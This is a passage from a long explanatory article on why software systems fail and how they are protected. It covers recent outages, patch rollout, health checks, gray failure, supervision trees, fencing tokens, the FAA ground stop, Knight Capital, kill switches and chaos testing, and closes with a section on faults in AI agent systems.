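On 17 November, NSANet, the National Security Agency's internal network for classified information, went offline. The Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* quotes the agency's explanation, "scheduled routine maintenance". Warner's office blamed a botched patch. Both can be true, since routine maintenance often includes patches, but the agency hasn't publicly confirmed that a botched patch was the cause.

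**Apple, 17 November.** Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare failed after an internal update. Apple did not explain what the update was for.

Microsoft's outage on 12 November doesn't fit the explanation well, because the faulty change dated from July. WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages* reports that Warner also excluded the grounding of US flights on 13 November.

Warner's account deserves some weight because he had spoken to experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026). But his statement of 17 November was preliminary and contained no technical findings, as IANS reported in *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also blamed patches and upgrades, but told Congress there was no sign that the outages were related.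 His two statements are compatible if the same pressure led different organisations to make separate mistakes. Hurried security patching is a reasonable hypothesis for JPMorgan, the NSA and Apple, but nobody has published the evidence needed to confirm it.

### Patch quickly or release slowly?

Releasing a security patch slowly limits how many machines a mistake in it can affect, but leaves the rest open to attack for longer. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that organisations can't always test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit known vulnerabilities in the meantime. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

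One solution is to rush only the most urgent patches. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Most patches could therefore go through a normal release. But an exploited vulnerability is identified as such only after somebody detects an attack. The former US security official Anne Neuberger also notes in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that AI helps attackers, too, find and use flaws.

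Urgent patches can still go out in stages if the stages are short. Four stages of ten minutes delay a patch by 40 minutes, which is long enough to catch a fault that crashes machines immediately. A week-long release would also catch some slower faults, but it would leave the last machines vulnerable about 250 times as long. For a vulnerability that attackers are already using, the short release seems clearly better than either a week's delay or no stages at all.

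Containing a faulty change is harder for an organisation that depends on old systems. A bank may have only one copy of a central program, so it has nowhere to run a canary. The number of patches is also a problem. Releasing 1,200 patches one after another, at 40 minutes each, would take 33 days, so engineers combine them. But if one patch in a bundle is faulty, rolling back the bundle reopens every vulnerability it had closed.

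Engineers can sometimes gain time by blocking an attack before it reaches the vulnerable program. They need to release that defence in stages too, since Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 began with a hurried change to such a defence.

Steinhauer expects the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities to peak and then fall as organisations repair the underlying flaws. Warner also expects systems to become safer, but predicts more outages first.

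## How is a misbehaving component detected and stopped?

Some faults pass every stage of a careful release, as Microsoft's gateway defect did in 2026. Engineers or their tools then have to find the failing component and stop it before it harms the rest of the system.

### Heartbeats, watchdogs and health checks

Many components send regular heartbeat messages to show that they are running, and a monitor treats a component as dead when several in a row fail to arrive. Waiting for more missed heartbeats makes detection slower but false alarms rarer. Suppose 1,000 servers each send a heartbeat every two seconds, and the network loses 1% of the messages at random:

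| Missed heartbeats before an alarm | Time to detect a crash | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 4 seconds | About 4,300 a day |
| 3 | Up to 6 seconds | About 43 a day |
| 4 | Up to 8 seconds | About 3 a week |
| 5 | Up to 10 seconds | One or two a year |

In practice, heartbeat losses come in bursts, because an overloaded server or network delays many heartbeats in a row. False alarms are therefore most common during an overload, when the service most needs its working servers.

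A watchdog timer does a similar job within one machine. It counts down and restarts the program or the machine if it reaches zero, so the program must reset it regularly. This works even when the network is down. But if a separate thread resets the timer, it can keep doing so while the threads doing the real work are stuck.

Engineers also have to decide how much a health check should cover. A check that only confirms the program responds will miss many faults. Querying the database as well catches more of them, but then a database problem makes every server look broken.

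This happened to Microsoft Azure's AI services in Sweden on 29 September 2026. According to the *Azure status history* (2026), a routine release emptied some caches at a busy time, and traffic to a shared backend service rose to about 20 times its normal level. The service's instances, or running copies, ran out of network connections and couldn't reach their database, which was healthy. Their health check required a database connection, so the platform kept restarting them, which left fewer to handle the load. Adding instances and memory didn't help. After more than five and a half hours, engineers removed the database from the health check, and the service recovered within 20 minutes.

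The next day, Azure had the opposite problem. During an update, some network gateways passed their health checks before they had loaded their routing settings. The update then moved on to the other gateway in each pair, and some customers lost both. The gateways reconnected after about 30 minutes, when they fell back on stored settings.

These outages support using one check to decide whether to restart a program and another to decide whether to send it traffic. The restart check should depend only on the program's own condition, since a restart can't repair its database. The traffic check should test whether the program can do useful work.

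### Gray failure

A system has a gray failure when at least one application using it observes a problem that the system's own monitor doesn't. This is the usual definition, and it comes from *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a study of incidents at Azure.

| | Monitor finds no problem | Monitor finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Users find no problem** | Normal operation, or a fault too small to matter yet | Early warning or false alarm |
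| **Users find a problem** | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, which the system can start to repair |

A memory leak often starts as a fault too small to matter. It becomes a gray failure when the program slows down, and an ordinary failure when the program crashes.

In some Azure incidents, a faulty driver cut a virtual machine off from the network. A program on the same physical machine kept forwarding its heartbeats to the monitor, so nobody repaired the virtual machine until a customer complained. Huang and colleagues report that gray failures like these cause most incidents in the cloud systems they know.

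Gray failures can also make redundancy harmful. Suppose a request makes 100 internal calls, each through one of n central switches chosen at random. The chance that it uses a particular switch at least once is:

1 − ((n − 1)/n)¹⁰⁰

The chance that a request passes through a given switch is practically 100% with 4 switches and still 99.8% with 16. If a switch crashes, the network routes traffic around it. But if a switch silently drops some messages, the network keeps using it, and nearly every request is at risk of delay. A network with 16 switches is about four times as likely to have such a fault as one with 4.

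Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something closer to what users experience, for example by sending test messages between servers. Combining error reports from many machines can also show which component they have in common. In one Azure incident, virtual machines had a growing number of storage errors before the storage system's own monitor detected the problem, which left time to prevent a cascade. But test messages add load to a system that may already be struggling, and most minor faults never become serious, so reacting to all of them would cause many false alarms.

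### Stopping as a repair

The simplest repair is often to restart a component. A component that "fails fast" stops itself as soon as it detects an error in its own state, before it can pass a wrong result to another component.

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposes programs with no normal shutdown procedure. The only way to stop one is to crash it, and it runs its recovery code every time it starts. Every program needs recovery code because any program can crash, but engineers rarely test it thoroughly. Running it at every start makes them more likely to find its bugs. Crashing can also be quicker. In an informal comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart after a clean shutdown and 48 after a crash.

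The off switch is outside the component. It may be the machine's power switch or an operating system command that kills a process. It doesn't use the component's code, so it works even when that code is stuck.

A component can crash safely only if it keeps its important data in a separate store that can survive a crash. Programs that call it need timeouts. Each request must also contain enough information for a new copy of the component to take over, including whether the request is idempotent. If restarts cause this little disruption, a recovery program can restart a component that it merely suspects is faulty.

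In Candea and Fox's prototype, restarting one component took less than a second. With faults present, the prototype completed 78% more requests than a version without such restarts. Candea and Fox expected crash-only systems to handle fewer requests per second in normal operation, but thought the tradeoff was worthwhile.

### One supervision tree

Erlang, a programming language first developed for telephone exchanges, organises restarts in a tree. A supervisor is a process that starts other processes, its children, and restarts them when they fail. The children may be supervisors themselves. Suppose the online shop uses this tree:

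```
shop supervisor
├── catalogue supervisor
│   ├── search
│   └── product pages
└── checkout supervisor (at most 3 restarts in 10 seconds)
    ├── payment connection
    ├── card charger
    └── receipt sender
```

Erlang/OTP's *OTP Design Principles* lets a supervisor restart only the failed child, all its children, or the failed child and those that started after it. The checkout supervisor uses the last of these rules:

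1. The receipt sender crashes. It started last, so the supervisor restarts nothing else.
2. An hour later, the payment connection crashes. The card charger and receipt sender still rely on the old connection, so the supervisor stops them and starts all three again in order.
3. The next day, the payment connection crashes one second after every start. At the fourth crash within 10 seconds, the checkout supervisor gives up. It stops its children and then itself.
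4. The shop supervisor starts a new checkout supervisor, which starts all three children again. Customers can still browse, because the catalogue has its own supervisor.
5. If the checkout supervisor fails too often, the shop supervisor also gives up. The whole program then stops, including the catalogue.

Restarts multiply across levels, as retries do. If the shop supervisor also allows three restarts, the payment connection can crash 16 times before the program stops.

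The restarts may also continue forever. In this example, the checkout supervisor fails every four seconds, so a shop supervisor that allows three restarts in 10 seconds never exceeds its limit. If the period is 60 seconds instead, the shop supervisor gives up at the fourth failure, after 16 seconds. Supervisors higher in the tree therefore usually need longer periods.

### What restarting can't cure

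A restart clears a program's memory, so it works well against memory leaks, stuck threads and bugs that depend on rare timing. It doesn't help if the same input triggers the bug every time, and it doesn't repair corrupted data in storage. Candea and Fox exclude data errors from their method, along with components that keep running but behave arbitrarily.

Restarting can make a shortage of capacity worse. Huang and colleagues describe an Azure storage server that was running out of capacity. A bug hid this from the program that assigned data to servers, so the program kept sending it more. The server crashed, restarted and received more data, then crashed again. Eventually a failure detector removed it from service. Its work moved to other servers, which ran short of capacity and failed in the same way, causing a cascade of failures.

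### When a "dead" server keeps writing

A monitor can't always distinguish a dead server from one that is slow or cut off. If a second server takes over and the first starts responding again, both may change the same data.

A lease, or temporary claim, reduces the risk of two servers writing to the same data because no other server can take over the data until the lease expires. But a server can check its lease, freeze before it writes, and resume after the lease has expired and another server has taken over. To block such late writes, each new lease comes with a higher number, called a fencing token, and the storage system refuses any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received.

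| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Server A receives a 30-second lease with token 7. |
| 29 | A confirms that its lease is valid, then freezes before writing. |
| 30 | The lease expires. |
| 31 | Server B receives a lease with token 8 and registers the number with the storage system. |
| 45 | A wakes up and sends its write with token 7. The storage system refuses it. |

Server B has to register its token before it reads the data. Otherwise a late write from A could arrive between B's read and its write.

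A similar check could have prevented the DNS fault that AWS reported in October 2025, by refusing any plan older than the one in use.

Fencing works only if the system receiving the write checks the token. A payment company that doesn't check the shop's tokens will accept a late charge, so the shop still needs an idempotency key. Another option is to cut power to the old server before the new one takes over.

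### The grounding of US flights in November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States because radar and radio links had become unreliable. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network carrying those links, was replacing old copper lines with fibre and installing new routers.

MeriTalk reports that the trouble began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time. The network was receiving only 200 to 250 connection attempts a second, but these overwhelmed its older routers, which had been in use for 25 years. Communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026) adds that the instability affected both primary and backup lines, so the backups gave little protection.

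Two sites appeared to be the source. One was a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician had installed a router that day. The other was a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. L3Harris blocked both sites, which stabilised the network. The FAA also turned off the broadcasting function on the routers at both sites and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. Flights resumed at 8:15 pm.

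About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Controllers could land them because some radio and radar links still worked. The FAA later paused the installation of new routers and switched off those already in use, according to The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop*.

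The latest finding on the cause is still preliminary. On 1 December, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that a technician had failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October and had returned on 13 November. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that, according to Bedford, the technician didn't know that the fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line.

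The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the router itself was sound and blamed L3Harris for configuring it in a way that made messages circulate repeatedly. He asked the department's inspector general to investigate both L3Harris and the FAA's oversight of it, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre. The manufacturer says the device worked as configured, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

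Everyone giving these explanations has a stake in who gets blamed, but they agree that new equipment flooded the network. A limit on the messages each site could send would therefore probably have helped, whichever account is right. The work took place on a busy Friday afternoon because Duffy's department had expected it to have little or no effect on national air traffic, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*.

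### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because it couldn't quickly stop a faulty program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an October 2013 order.

The program, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In late July, a Knight technician installed new code on seven of the servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the feature.

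When orders using the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades and left Knight with unwanted positions of roughly $6.65 billion.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

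The SEC found that Knight had violated the market access rule, which applies to brokers that trade directly on exchanges. These brokers must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches an exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they are duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards and review them regularly.

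Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted positions, but the limit wasn't connected to any control that could stop new orders. At the average rate that morning, the positions grew by $2 million in less than a second, too fast for a person watching a screen to react, so only an automatic control could have enforced the limit.

### What a kill switch needs

A kill switch has to put the system in a known safe state. For Knight, this would have meant sending no new orders, though the firm would still have had to sell or cover the positions it already held. Turning off every system at once may be dangerous. The FAA stopped new departures but kept the remaining radar and radio links running so that aircraft could land. Similarly, an online shop might refuse new payments but finish those in progress. An AI agent stopped halfway through a task can leave unfinished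 work behind.

Engineers also need to test the switch under realistic conditions. When Knight tried to return to the old code, the problem got worse because the old code contained the fault. A test with the new flag turned on could have revealed this.

Somebody on duty needs the authority to use the switch before anyone knows the cause. Knight had no procedures for serious incidents, and its staff kept investigating while losses grew by about $10 million a minute. At that rate, even an unnecessary pause of several minutes would probably have cost far less than waiting for a diagnosis.

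The switch must not depend on the system it is meant to stop. During the AWS outage of December 2021, engineers were trying to repair a congested network with tools that ran on that same network. A control outside the faulty component, such as a switch that cuts its power or blocks its network connection, is more reliable. L3Harris could block the two FAA sites without relying on the routers there.

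### When automation removes too much

Automatic stopping does harm when it removes capacity that a service still needs, as AWS's health checks did in October 2025. Engineers can prevent this by limiting how much automation may remove at once. Suppose the shop's 20 web servers run at 60% of capacity and the owner wants to keep them below 90%. The load is 12 servers' worth, so at least 14 servers must stay:

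20 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 13.3

Automation may therefore remove up to six servers. If the servers run at 80% of capacity, it may remove only two. All the tools that can remove servers must share one limit, since three tools that each remove two would take out six.

If many servers fail their health checks together, the cause is much more likely to be something they share, such as the network, a dependency or the check itself, than many separate faults. If each of 20 servers independently has a 1% chance of being broken, the chance that at least ten are broken at once is less than one in 100 trillion. Removing the servers won't fix a shared cause, so by default Envoy ignores health check results when fewer than half of a group's servers pass, and spreads requests over all of them.

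A safety check can also approve a dangerous action if it receives the wrong information. On 23 July 2026, Microsoft planned to repair one optical network device in its West US region. The company's final review, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), describes a defect in the program that listed the devices the repair would affect. The defect expanded the list to every optical device connecting one data centre to the outside network.

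A safety check then examined each device on the list separately. Removing any one device was safe because the others would remain, but removing all of them cut the data centre's connection to the outside network. The check's designers hadn't expected a request covering a whole data centre. A fixed limit on the number of devices in one request would have stopped the operation even though the list was wrong.

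The automatic rollback also failed because it needed the connection that the operation had cut. Network World's *Microsoft’s Californian outage* reports that traffic into and out of the region was disrupted for about five hours, while services running entirely inside it were unaffected.

Limits on automatic removal can keep broken equipment in service. In March 2025, both network devices in a redundant pair at an Azure site in Toronto failed within six hours, according to Microsoft. Automation had already removed the first when the second began to drop traffic, so removing the second would have left the site with neither. When automation reaches its limit, it should therefore alert an engineer, who can decide whether to move users elsewhere or keep the faulty device running.

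## How can engineers know that the protections will work?

Timeouts, fallbacks and kill switches matter only when something else has gone wrong, so ordinary use hardly tests them. One of the online shop's web servers makes 20 payment calls a second, so it runs its normal payment code about 1.7 million times a day, and most bugs in that code soon show up. If the payment service fails twice a year, the code that handles the failure runs on only two days a year. Between failures, developers may change the surrounding program hundreds of times.

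### Errors the software had already reported

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 severe, user-reported failures chosen at random from the developers' bug records for five widely used data systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase. The developers had designed all five systems to survive the loss of a machine, yet 48 of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or their data.

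In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected and signalled a non-fatal error but then handled it incorrectly. The same happened in only 25% of the other 150 failures.

| What the error-handling code did | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored the error, or only recorded it in a log | 25% |
| Shut everything down for an error that didn't require it | 8% |
| Contained a note that the code was unfinished | 2% |
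| Failed every time it ran, for a reason specific to that system | 23% |
| Contained a more complex bug | 34% |
| Error handling was not at fault | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 58%, the share that simple tests or a careful code review could have exposed. In one case, developers wanted storage servers to shut down if they were running the wrong version of the software. But their code handled every error the same way, so a brief glitch in the central server shut down every storage server. A test that made the central server return one unexpected error would have revealed the mistake. Such tests need little equipment, since three machines are enough to reproduce 98% of the 198 failures.

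Injecting errors at random may not expose these bugs, because some appear only after a rare sequence of events. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each piece of error-handling code and working backwards to a test that triggers it. They also wrote a program that searches source code for the simplest mistakes. Developers of nine systems fixed or confirmed 143 of the problems it found.

The 92% figure comes from a sample that leaves out all the errors that software handled correctly, so it doesn't show that most error-handling code is bad. A high share is also to be expected, because these systems tolerate ordinary faults and a complete outage usually requires a protection to fail as well. HBase alone accounted for 21 of the 48 cases.

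### Has the finding held?

In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), Liu, Lu and colleagues examined serious incidents at Microsoft Azure over six months in 2018. Software bugs caused 112 of them, about 40%. In 31% of the 112, the software failed to detect or handle a fault. Where error-handling code contributed, it ignored the error in 35% of cases, overreacted in 35% and had a bug of its own in 30%.

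These are much the same mistakes as in the earlier study, but 31% is far below 92%. A fairer comparison is with all 198 failures in the earlier sample, about 41% of which involved faulty error handling. That comparison is still imperfect, because the Azure figure covers more kinds of fault, including components that hung or corrupted data without signalling an error, and because Microsoft injects faults before release, which should remove some of these bugs. Faulty error handling has therefore remained a major source of incidents, but the Azure study doesn't confirm that it explains nearly all of the worst ones.

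Redundancy also depends on code that rarely runs. In the 597 public outages that Gunawi and colleagues collected, backups often failed to help because one step in the recovery went wrong. The system has to detect the failure and switch to the backup, and the backup has to work. One service monitored surges in reads and writes but not in login requests, and elsewhere the switching code failed to start backup generators. If each of the three steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, recovery fails about one time in seven (1 − 0.95³). Guo, McDirmid and colleagues (2016) warn in *Failure Recovery* that recovery code can also spread a small failure from machine to machine until the whole service is down.

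Developers' existing tests don't cover the code that retries failed operations well. In *Principles and Tool Support for Detecting Latent Bugs in Modern Software Systems*, Stoica (2025) found that an average of about 10% of unit tests, which each check one small part of a program, reached this code, with a range of 4% to 27% between applications. To test a retry, a unit test must also make the first attempt fail.

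### A fault as an experiment

Fault injection means deliberately causing an error or a delay to see how a system responds. Chaos engineering does this as a controlled experiment, usually on the live service.

Suppose each of the shop's 20 web servers makes 30 calls a second to the "customers also bought" service, and each call takes 50 milliseconds. The calls have their own pool of ten threads and a timeout of one second. If a call fails, the page loads without the panel. Engineers could test this design as follows:

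1. They choose a measure of normal service, such as the share of visitors who place an order.
2. They predict that it will stay the same if the panel service fails or slows down.
3. They send 5% of visitors, chosen at random, to one web server, and another 5% to a second server for comparison.
4. They inject one fault into the first server's calls. A program ends the experiment if orders fall sharply.
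5. They compare the two groups.

| Injected fault | Threads needed | What visitors get |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Pages with the panel |
| Every call fails immediately | Almost none | Pages without the panel |
| Every call takes 900 ms longer | 28.5 | The panel almost a second late on a third of pages, and no panel on the rest |

The immediate failures show that the fallback works, but the delay shows that the timeout is too long. Each call finishes in 950 milliseconds, just within the limit, so the timeout never takes effect. The ten threads can complete only about 10 of the 30 calls a second, and the pool rejects the rest. The number of orders may barely change, so engineers also need to compare loading times and rejected calls.

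If they shorten the timeout to 200 milliseconds and repeat the delay, the calls need 30 × 0.2 = 6 threads. The pool has enough threads, so every page loads without the panel after a fifth of a second.

Small groups limit what such an experiment can detect. If each group has 10,000 visitors and 5% of them normally order, chance alone can make the totals differ by about 60 orders, or 12%. Engineers would quickly notice a broken checkout but could easily miss a 5% loss of sales.

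### Netflix's automated experiments

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a Netflix system that deliberately causes failures in production to test how the service copes. In one example, Netflix tests whether people can still watch videos when the service that remembers where they stopped is down. It randomly assigns 1% of users to a group whose calls to that service fail and another 1% to a comparison group, then compares how many videos start in each.

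Experiments on customers carry risk, so Netflix runs them only on weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm and limits them to 5% of the traffic in a region. Netflix's main monitoring data can be five minutes old, so a separate program counts video starts every second and ends an experiment that does too much harm.

At first, teams had to design their own experiments, and few did. The researchers then built Monocle, a program that lists each service's dependencies and ranks possible experiments. It gives a higher score to dependencies that more requests use or that callers retry more often. Monocle doesn't run experiments that it classifies as unsafe, such as making a call fail when no fallback exists. It therefore tests protections that developers have already built, but its list also helps engineers notice missing ones. The list revealed some contradictory timeouts before anyone had injected a fault.

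The published results are limited. Basiri and colleagues report "several cases" of badly set timeouts and of services that were more important than their owners thought. In one case, a delay of about 900 milliseconds filled a thread pool because the timeout was far longer than normal response times. They don't say how many experiments they ran or whether outages became rarer. Engineers also had to check each apparent problem by hand, which was slow.

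A system that withstands one kind of failure in an experiment may not withstand a different failure of the same service. Netflix coped well when one service returned errors in an experiment, but later had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them.

### Google's disaster exercises

Google tests its staff and procedures as well as its software. O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* dates the company's Disaster Recovery Testing programme to 2006. The annual exercise lasts several days and involves hundreds of employees, according to *Weathering the Unexpected*.

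In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its California headquarters by taking down a data centre and disconnecting the headquarters. Some teams tried to keep their services running by moving them to their own workstations, but the disconnection cut those off too. Login systems failed in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their computers. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the alerts, but redirecting them required a system that the exercise had disabled.

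The emergency communications plan also failed. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, but Google discovered that the call could hold only 40.

Google can exempt services that it already knows will fail a test, since breaking them would teach nothing new. Nobody can claim in advance that a service would pass. The exercises have caused accidental outages and some lost revenue, but the experts needed to repair the damage are on hand.

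### Testing beyond the expected peak

A load test usually checks whether a service can handle its busiest expected hour. It doesn't show what happens above that level, or whether the service recovers afterwards. In the simulations by Isaacs and colleagues, for example, a server that could easily handle normal traffic still got stuck after a surge.

Suppose the shop expects at most 800 requests a second. A fuller test could have five stages:

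1. Send 800 requests a second, as an ordinary load test would.
2. Raise the load until goodput falls, to see whether load shedding works.
3. Return to 800 and measure how long recovery takes.
4. If the service stays down, cut the load in steps until it recovers. Operators then know roughly how much traffic to refuse in a real outage.
5. Shut everything down and restart it with empty caches.

Google distinguishes resilience testing, which checks that a service survives a fault, from recovery testing, which checks that it can return to normal after a full shutdown. The last stage is a recovery test.

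Test traffic must behave like traffic from real customers, who keep arriving when a server slows down and whose browsers may retry. Suppose instead that 100 test programs each wait for an answer before sending the next request. If answers take a tenth of a second, the programs send a total of 1,000 requests a second. If the server slows down and answers take a second, they send only 100. The load falls as the server slows, so the test never produces a lasting overload.

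Realistic hardware and traffic also matter in tests, as Microsoft found when its load tests missed the gateway defect. Walcer and colleagues describe a similar problem at Google Calendar, where tests run before an outage did not follow the same path through the software as real use.

### Simulation and model checking

Testing every combination of settings on real servers would take too long. Isaacs and colleagues can analyse a setting in seconds with a mathematical model and in minutes with a simulation. An emulator, which uses real servers and network software but does no real work, takes hours. The faster methods are less accurate. After one surge, retries made up a 20% larger share of requests in the emulator than in the simulation.

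Engineers use model checking to look for mistakes in a design. They write a small model of the design in a precise language, and a program explores every order in which the model's steps can happen. A model of the AWS system that failed in October 2025 could include two Enactors, a few plans and the clean-up of old plans. If the model let one Enactor pause between checking a plan and applying it, the program should find the order of events that deleted the live addresses. However, engineers have to think of including the pause, and the real code may not match the model. Microsoft uses TLA+, a language for writing such models, for some of Azure's protocols.

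### How good is the evidence?

Most evidence about these practices comes from companies that describe their own systems. For example, Isaacs and colleagues at AWS write that timeouts, load shedding and similar protections prevent or limit the vast majority of cloud failures, but they give no figures. They may well be right, since such companies see thousands of small faults that customers never notice, but outsiders can't check the claim.

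Public records of outages have gaps too. Gunawi and colleagues relied on news stories and companies' reports, which favour popular services, and only 69% of the outages had a known duration. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that cloud services have no standard evaluation of reliability, whereas government bodies evaluate the safety of cars.

Severe outages are also too rare for engineers to tell quickly whether a practice reduces them. Suppose a company has four a year on average and adopts a practice that halves the rate. A year with two outages would be weak evidence of this, because without any improvement the company would still have a 24% chance of two or fewer. Over five years, the company would expect 20 outages without the practice, and the chance of ten or fewer would be about 1%. But by then the service would have changed, so engineers couldn't be sure what had caused the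 improvement.

Academic research fills only part of this gap. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reviews 508 studies of monitoring and diagnosis. Of the studies whose evidence the reviewers could classify by type, 16% used production data or real deployments.

The evidence is much stronger for individual tests than for whole testing programmes. If an injected delay fills a thread pool, engineers know that the timeout is wrong and can confirm the repair by repeating the test. Whether companies that run many such tests have fewer outages is still largely unmeasured.

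### People or automatic safeguards?

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain many small faults and normally run partly broken. They keep working because people notice problems and adapt. A major accident needs several small failures to combine, so Cook considered it misleading to name a single root cause. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 fits this description, since it happened only because a defect, redirected traffic and missing capacity combined. Researchers in resilience engineering, the field that developed such ideas, study how people adapt and what information, practice and authority they need to do it.

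Two examples from Google offer some support, because staff took actions that no plan included. Walcer and colleagues report that an engineer narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a harmful change could spread from it. In a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre had to buy diesel but didn't know the emergency purchasing procedure. They found an employee who was willing to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

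But people can be too slow or make matters worse, and Knight Capital's staff did both. In March 2023, several of Google's network devices failed almost simultaneously, and the resulting six-day outage affected an estimated 70% of services to some degree. Walcer and colleagues concluded that when a clear signal identifies a known failure, software should start the remedy and engineers can look for the cause later. Many remedies are simple enough for software to start. In the Azure study, Liu and colleagues found that engineers ended 56% of the incidents without changing the faulty code, most often with steps such as restarting programs or moving work elsewhere.

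Incident reports can't settle whether to rely on automation or people, because they rarely describe the outages that people prevented. Automation is better when harm spreads in seconds and the safe response is known, but a combination of faults that nobody foresaw still needs people who understand the system. Google's exercises test whether enough people understand it by barring some of the experts and managers from taking part.

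## How do systems built around AI agents fail?

An ordinary program follows steps that its developers wrote. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the steps as the program runs. Agents have the usual faults of software, plus some that come from the model's choices.

### The agent loop

Suppose the online shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken:

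1. The program around the model sends it the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of tools, such as "look up an order" and "issue a refund".
2. The model writes a tool call, for example a request to look up order 5512.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and chooses the next action.
5. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

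Everything except the model's choices is ordinary software and fails in ordinary ways. A password expires, a database is down, or the program can't read the format of a tool call. The new faults arise in steps 2 and 4. The model may call a tool that doesn't exist, look up the wrong order, or refund a lamp that the customer wanted replaced. A wrong result also stays in the text, so it can influence every later choice.

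### Most recorded faults are ordinary

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 popular open-source projects for building or running agents. They drew a random sample of 385 and sorted the faults by hand into 34 types. Their published counts for the four main parts of an agent system add up to 370:

| Part of the system | Faults | Largest group |
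|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and error handling | 155 | Missing or incompatible software libraries (72) |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | The connection to the language model, such as a wrong setting (48) |
| Context and memory | 67 | Misread or badly formatted input (59) |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | Files, databases and other shared resources (21) |

Mismatched data formats were the most common root cause, at 28%. Models and tools often return loosely structured output, but the next program expects an exact format. Changes in outside libraries caused another 22%. Only 24 faults showed up as odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its assigned role.

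This sample probably understates the faults that are particular to agents. It contains only problems that developers closed or fixed in code, and when a model makes a poor choice, there may be no code to correct. Only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications, while 234 came from frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, 84% said the list covered the faults they had encountered. But some named faults it missed, including output with the right format and the wrong content, and agents that finish a task but keep calling a service until they reach its rate limit.

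### What the model changes

A model's wrong answer often looks just like a right one. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, points out that tools and other agents can then work from invented information without receiving any error signal. Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers react to errors and delays, so they don't catch these answers. Ordinary software can fail silently too. The shop's voucher bug did, but it produced the same wrong total whenever a basket held two vouchers, so one good test would have found it.

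An agent given the same input twice may act differently. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) attributes this to randomness in how models generate text, vague instructions, and tools such as search engines whose results change. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for ordinary code. An agent that does something harmful in 2% of runs has a 67% chance of passing 20 tests in a row, and testers need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. The variation can also help, since a second attempt may avoid the mistake.

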